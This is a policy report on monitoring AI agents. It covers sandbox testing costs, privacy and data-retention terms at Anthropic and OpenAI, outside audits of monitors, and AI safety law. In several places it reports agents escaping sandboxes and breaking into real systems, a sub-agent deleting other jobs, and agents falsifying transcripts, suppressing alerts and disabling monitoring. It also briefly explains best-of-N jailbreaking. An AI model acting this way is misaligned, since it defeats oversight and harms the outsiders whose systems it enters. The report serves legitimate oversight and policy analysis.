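Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, until early October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that pause, so AISI couldn't run those evaluations on the model when it came out. But AISI could still test Astra's restraint before the release, because its simulation didn't connect to any real network.

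The burden on small testers is harder to measure, because the published accounts come mostly from large organisations. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. They still missed the error in the router. A small tester without such partners would probably miss more or have to pay someone to check.

Supervision may also cost more than the model. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $429 for a GPT-6 Astra solution, so 12 runs at that price would cost about $5,100. If each run took the median 42.6 hours, running them one after another would take about three weeks, with someone on call day and night. Running them all at once would take less than two days, or about five eight-hour shifts, but a fault in the set-up could then affect all 12 before anyone noticed.

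Because of these burdens, a tester may do fewer runs, which weakens restraint tests the most. If a model never oversteps in 12 independent runs, its true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence). With 300 such runs, the upper limit is about 1%. A small tester would therefore do better to use simulations for restraint, which needs many runs, and save its closely supervised runs for capability, where one verified success shows that the model can do the task.

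## What does monitoring cost in privacy?

To judge what an agent is doing, a monitor has to read much of what the agent reads and writes. That can include passwords, private messages and business secrets, and some of it may belong to people who don't know the agent exists. The loss of privacy depends largely on what happens to this material after the monitor reads it.

### Whose information is in a transcript?

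Suppose a security company tests an unreleased model on a copy of a bank's network, with the bank's permission. The sandbox has a fault, and the agent gets out. (The case is invented.) The transcript might contain the following:

| Passage | Who would want it withheld | What the monitor needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The task, and the steps that solve it | The tester, from the developer | The list of permitted targets |
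| A settings file with a password and three bank employees' names | The bank and the employees, from everyone else | Where the password came from and where the agent used it |
| An error message that names an engineer at the developer | The engineer, from the tester and the public | Nothing |
| The model's full reasoning | The developer, from competitors | The agent's plan |
| An email about a medical appointment, from a stranger's mailbox | The stranger, from all the others | The fact that the mailbox was out of scope |

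The monitor needs much less than the transcript contains. Software could replace the password with the same label everywhere before the monitor reads the transcript, so the monitor can still follow where the password goes. Redacting the email is harder because nobody expected the agent to reach that mailbox. An investigator may also need the original later to tell the stranger what the agent read.

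Developers also have a reason to keep the transcript private, since a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic summarises its models' thinking before customers see it. On Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the agent writes between tool calls. A customer that runs its own monitor may therefore have only a paraphrase to check, while Anthropic's monitor can read the original.

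When a developer monitors its internal agents, it also collects information about its employees. A transcript shows what an employee asked for and when, so a manager could use it to judge the employee instead of the agent. People at Anthropic read very little of this material because its offline monitoring sends them about 50 agent runs a week. But leaving employees out of the records can also leave out harmful actions by agents. Anthropic had no monitoring record of the sub-agent that deleted other jobs because it did not log the AI use of the employee involved.

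### Reading, storage, human review and sharing

People often use "monitoring" for four separate acts: automated reading, storage, human reading and sharing. Software can check the text and discard it immediately. If the text is stored, a thief or a court might get it. If a person reads it, they may recognise a name. If it is shared with another organisation, the original holder then has little control over it.

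Blocking risky actions in real time mainly requires software to read the agent's steps. If the developer stores nothing, the customer's software normally has to resend the earlier steps with each request, so the monitor can read the run so far without an archive. It can no longer do this once the agent replaces those steps with a summary or the work continues in a new session.

A later investigation requires storing records and usually having people read them. It may also require sharing them, for example with a victim. Anthropic relied on stored transcripts when it investigated contractor chats that had run without its biological-weapons classifiers. The setting that turned off the classifiers had also turned off the record of their flags, so Anthropic ran a different classifier over the transcripts. Excluding deliberate red-teaming, that classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic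 found no concerning misuse in them.

However, stored text is a risk even if nobody at the developer reads it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that The New York Times and other plaintiffs had asked a court to make it keep all user content indefinitely. The court's order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but not API customers whose data OpenAI never stored. The blogger Simon Willison notes that the obligation ended that October, with some exceptions. A developer can therefore keep a promise to delete data after 30 days only if no court orders otherwise.

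Investigations can also spread a victim's data. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's database, any rows it displayed would have become part of the transcript. Anthropic would then have had to keep those rows to investigate, and sharing the unredacted transcript with an outside investigator would have passed them on.

### The conflict with zero data retention

Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this option for its Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026. Organisations with ZDR had to accept 30 days of storage to use these models. They could keep ZDR for other models, and consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

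Anthropic defended the rule in its August Risk Report. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. But Anthropic considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A system that compares requests and blocks the account after 20 would cut that chance to 18%. This is a good argument for storing requests for some time, but not for 30 days, since an attacker could send all 300 in an hour.

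The argument for longer storage is that it helps detect slower campaigns and the use of stolen credentials. An OpenAI executive told Axios that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Someone who steals a customer's API key might send requests that look ordinary individually but differ from the customer's usual work. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen access against the customer itself, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

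That is some evidence for the rule, although Anthropic gives no figures on how often the 30 days mattered. Anthropic (2026) also reported in September that all the misuse cases in its latest threat review involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, the models the rule was written for. This doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary, because those models were new and had stronger safeguards, and the rule itself may have deterred attackers.

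### What the terms are now

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing on August 19. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, but OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the content, for instance to appeal. OpenAI also wants to use the system to detect agents that overstep, such as one that keeps working after the user tells it to stop.

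On September 1, Anthropic followed with a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated checks on a rolling window of traffic. The system keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends flags directly to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases, starting in the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

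Anthropic granted that exemption less than three weeks after the Risk Report had called retention essential. For the exempted customers, it gave up the stored records it had said it needed to detect long campaigns. It may have judged the risk acceptable for a few months with customers it knew, but the exemption makes the retention rule look more negotiable than the Risk Report implied.

Reports also conflict on how long customers must keep the data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that the requirement is still 30 days, while The Stack reports that customers can follow their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement does not specify the length of the rolling window.

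By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in its logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's November terms let it withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers if it notifies them in writing, but they do not exclude its most capable models from ZDR as a group.

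| Terms | Who they apply to | Where the content is | What the developer's staff can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | ZDR customers who want Mythos-class models, unless exempt | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud provider | Content that approved reviewers open, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's interim ZDR | Eligible customers using Fable 5 or 5.1 | Anthropic does not store it | Nothing |
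| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Eligible customers who opt in | In the customer's cloud account | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Approved customers who set up their own storage | In storage the customer controls | Only an alert's category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Customers for whom OpenAI has withdrawn ZDR on a model | Encrypted, with OpenAI | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
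| OpenAI's Safety Retention | The same, where OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | The flagged content |

Even ZDR has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents is not eligible for ZDR and stores the agent's working data until the customer deletes it. ZDR also covers only the developer, so if an agent sends a customer's file to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

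Whether these systems satisfy data-protection law depends on the details. A Gartner analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) thinks that safety systems compatible with ZDR may help companies comply with GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and HIPAA (the US health-privacy law). But OpenAI allows health data under both of its retention options for customers who have signed its healthcare agreement, so storage does not automatically rule out health data.

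### What the remedies protect and what they miss

**Short retention** limits how much a thief or a court can obtain, but also what an investigator can find. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the records of the January and April intrusions would have been gone before anyone searched for them. An attacker could also send ten requests, one every ten days, so that a 30-day window never held more than four of them.

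A developer could delete the content but keep a short record of what the monitor concluded. A system can't detect patterns of behaviour over time without keeping some record, as an analyst at Greyhound Research told CBINEWS. But even a short record reveals something about the customer. If a law firm's agent looks up the same company 400 times in a week, the record could reveal a planned merger even if it contains no text from the firm's documents.

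**Letting people read conversations only after a monitor flags them** keeps most conversations private, but how many depends on the false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of a million innocent sessions and people read every flagged one, they will read about 1,000 innocent sessions. A second automated check would reduce that number, so it can protect privacy as well as save staff time. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a false alarm may also keep the customer's data in storage longer.

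Reviewers who read only flagged sessions can't find out what the monitor missed. Under OpenAI's Private Retention, the company may also keep a sample of requests for automated review. A second model could then look for missed cases without a person reading anything, though it might miss the same cases as the monitor.

**Alerts without content** don't let the developer check whether they are right. A "cyberattack" alert from a bank could mean that a criminal has stolen its API key or that its own security team is testing its defences. OpenAI would have to ask the bank which it was. According to the Greyhound analyst, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate the case, whereas OpenAI wants to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

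Customer-held logs suit large companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that customers objected mainly to who would review their data. Many have staff already cleared to see privileged legal files or drug-safety reports. The article also notes that the 100 or more companies that advised Anthropic were a self-selected group of large buyers. A company without a security team may get the same alert but have nobody to investigate it.

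Leaving the investigation to the customer works worst when the customer is at fault. A criminal who controls the account would receive the warning about his own attack. OpenAI can still suspend such an account, because it learns the category and severity of each alert. If a customer's agent has harmed an outsider, the customer may hold the only full record and have a strong reason not to share it.

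Technical protection could reduce the need to trust either side. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a machine's memory that the operator can't read. Remote attestation lets a customer verify which software is running there. The customer could release its decryption key only to an approved monitor that outputs nothing but an alert. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are awkward because each one replaces the software the customer approved, and a developer may need to update its monitor quickly after a new kind of attack.

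### Keeping a test secret from the developer

Outside testers have another reason to want privacy. If a developer's later models train on a test, even by accident, their scores no longer reliably measure their ability. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a 100-task test. If 20 tasks leak into its training data and it learns the answers to all of them, its expected score rises to 52% with no improvement in ability.

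ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning, requires ZDR from every developer whose models it tests. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A safety rule thus prevented an independent measurement of one of the most capable models available. Anthropic says it never trains on enterprise data without explicit permission, but a tester that relies on secrecy cannot easily verify this. The interim exemption would remove the obstacle if Anthropic counts testers as eligible customers.

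ZDR prevents the developer from keeping a copy of a test, but it cannot keep the test completely secret, because the model has to receive the task to attempt it. Testers also have to check that each of the developer's services they use is eligible for ZDR. OpenAI's interface for running evaluations, for example, is not.

For government testers, a leak could do more harm than spoiling a test score. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may need correct answers to score against, and those answers could be dangerous. A hacking exercise modelled on a government network could reveal how that network is defended. The record of a successful attack on a monitor is also sensitive. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic left specific ways to disable its monitoring out of the public Risk Report, partly to keep them out of future training data.

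But the developer needs the transcript when something goes wrong. In mid-August, more than two weeks after AISI had stopped its runs, Anthropic had still not reviewed the transcripts of its model's actions. There is also public pressure to share. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the prompts and reasoning in its own incidents.

A tester could run the monitor itself, keep the transcripts under its own encryption key, and agree with the developer before the test which events would require it to share them. After an ordinary run, the developer would get the scores and the number of flags. After an escape, it would get the full transcript of that run, with any strangers' data removed where possible. A monitoring model that runs on another company's servers would reveal the test to that company. The tester could avoid this by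 running an open-weight model on its own machines, although that model may be worse at recognising what a stronger agent is doing.

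## Who checks the monitoring, and is any of it required by law?

When a developer evaluates its own monitoring, it chooses what to count as coverage and which test cases to use for measuring the detection rate, so the results can mislead even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only while gathering transcripts for METR, and outsiders produced the July estimate of how much of OpenAI's internal traffic its monitors could read. Most outside checks happen because a developer agreed to them. The laws discussed below deal more with published safety plans and incident reports than with how well a monitor works.

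### What a checker has to see

The monitor's settings show which traffic it reads, who receives its alerts and which teams are exempt. These settings can differ from the written policy, for example when the policy covers every agent but a configuration file excludes an entire computing cluster.

Missed cases are harder to check because nobody has a list of them. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs and correctly flags 40. A checker then reads 3,000 of the unflagged runs, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged runs could be bad. The monitor could therefore have missed about 1,000 bad runs and caught only 4% of the total.

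Planting known cases is more efficient. If the checker inserts 60 harmful runs and the monitor flags 54, its detection rate for runs of that kind is probably between 80% and 95%. That estimate doesn't cover kinds of harm the checker didn't think to plant, so it's worth using both methods. To plant cases, the checker needs permission to feed transcripts to the monitor or run agents on the developer's systems.

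The checker also needs raw transcripts, because a summary includes the developer's interpretation. In July, a summary of Anthropic's incidents would probably have repeated the models' claim that nothing was real. Staff can explain what happened after an alert, which the monitor's settings don't show. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the ExploitGym run in June.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

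### Outside reviews of the monitors

In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11.

For the exercise at OpenAI, the company gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA reports that they had to work on site with an escort and use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers weren't free to disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

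METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter check, based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review like this can reveal weak arguments and missing safeguards, but not whether the monitors work as Anthropic describes.

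METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents should be able to go deeper. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This should let METR look for earlier warning signs and ask why nobody acted on them. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. Its November report on Anthropic is about something else (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*).

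### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They are embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside a developer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

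Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

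Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison is useful but flattering, because a bank can't choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the criteria for evaluators. Those criteria do include financial and operational independence and the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong.

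An earlier, separate METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

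METR could still disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a review of monitoring had similar redactions, readers would learn whether METR trusted the monitors but would have to accept much of the reasoning without seeing it.

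### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of the agreements at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Connection to monitoring | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Looks for failures the monitors missed; a separate monitor assessment is planned | One run at first; the two sides haven't settled the scope of the monitor assessment |
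| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Assesses whether safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Indirect, since it examines tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Helps OpenAI monitor training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

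METR's planned assessment of the monitors would be the most direct check, but OpenAI has agreed to it only in preliminary terms. In the meantime, METR can read monitoring records from the selected training run and search the same run for problems that the monitors missed. That could give a useful estimate of how often the monitors catch problems during training, but much less information about employees' use of agents, where OpenAI handles alerts differently.

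Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected one. Apollo will have access to the monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which should help it judge these two claims.

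Goodfire's role is closer to building a monitor than to auditing one. thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of its independence. But if its tools become part of OpenAI's monitoring, someone else will need to check them.

### Is this the access OpenAI promised?

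On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on what such arrangements should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer.
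- The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, terms of access and findings after a limited redaction process, and can speak to the company's board.
- The developer cannot retaliate for unflattering findings, and funding doesn't depend on the results.
- Access matches that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

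OpenAI does well on the second condition because its four organisations give it more variety than Anthropic, where only METR has reached the top tier. Goodfire may not meet the first condition if its work for OpenAI counts as significant business. Anthropic doesn't fully meet the fifth condition, because the letter exempts customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data but not model architecture.

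OpenAI falls further short on access. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An alert that staff argued about and then dismissed might appear only in those messages.

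Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but makes staff much less useful as a source on problems that left no written record.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to approve members of some research teams, choose whom they speak to and set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap for monitoring, because a good monitor could pass a technical assessment even if people routinely ignore its alert rule.

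Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three may resent being fired, but they also know how earlier outside work was run. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

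OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

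That is much more than outsiders usually get. It also covers much of what Apollo Research has argued a third party needs to assess a training run: intermediate versions of the model, training records, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The terms may be good enough for a narrow technical question, such as whether a monitor misses deception in one training run, though the critics are right that this isn't employee-level access.

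### Access and security

Wider access also creates risks. An evaluator who knows what a monitor misses has information that could help someone evade it, and one who works with several developers could carry trade secrets between them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that this is why Anthropic withholds model architecture by default. The METR team at Anthropic also works in isolation, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material.

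Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a system and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets the evaluator examine the system's inner workings, including a model's weights. More access generally comes with more documentation. A minor update may need only black-box access, while a new model with potentially dangerous abilities may justify white-box access.

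The same idea works for monitors, although the levels were designed for models:

| Access | What the checker could do | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit harmful and harmless transcripts and count the alerts | Which real activity never reaches the monitor |
| Grey-box | Also read settings, alert records and a sample of transcripts | Faults in the code and ways around the monitor |
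| White-box | Also inspect the code and attack the system from inside | Mainly what staff know but never wrote down |

Most of a monitoring check doesn't require the model's weights or architecture, so a developer could give a checker full access to its monitoring settings and alert history while keeping its most valuable secrets private. Raw transcripts are harder to share because they may contain customers' data or reveal research methods, but the checker could read them on the developer's machines, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's material. The evaluator has responsibilities too. For example, Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and doesn't let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest.

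Restrictions on speaking to staff are harder to justify on security grounds. A company can tell employees not to discuss architecture, and it doesn't need a manager to decide in advance who may talk. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the three dismissals involved sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be reluctant to tell an assessor anything they aren't sure they're allowed to share.

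### What the rules require

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that risk.

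SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of monitoring. But if a developer promises a specific kind of monitoring in its framework and then doesn't do it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

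Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require physical harm or a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

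The attack on Hugging Face might fit that last category, because some agents falsified parts of their transcripts and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But the state would have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents fit less well, since the company found no attempt to hide evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. A short deadline helps only if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest April intrusion, so even if a 72-hour rule had covered it, the report would have come about three months after the intrusion.

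The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers must show that they comply, either by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary, or by other means.

The Code lists monitoring of inputs and outputs among possible safeguards. It gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also goes further than California on outside evaluation by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator despite a proper search. The evaluators don't have to audit the monitors around the model. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market,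 so it is less clear how far they cover a model that a company uses only for internal research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September, is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitment under the Accord to independent checks of its safety controls. If OpenAI ended the assessments early, nobody could use the Accord to make it continue them.

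### California's lawsuit

On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of failing to adequately secure and monitor its tests. The state brings one claim under its Unfair Competition Law and one under public nuisance law, but none directly under SB 53.

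The complaint alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta says there were 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says this figure counts cases in which, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks.

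No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although it could count violations very differently. A court order could matter much more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The court would then have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring,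 which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer.
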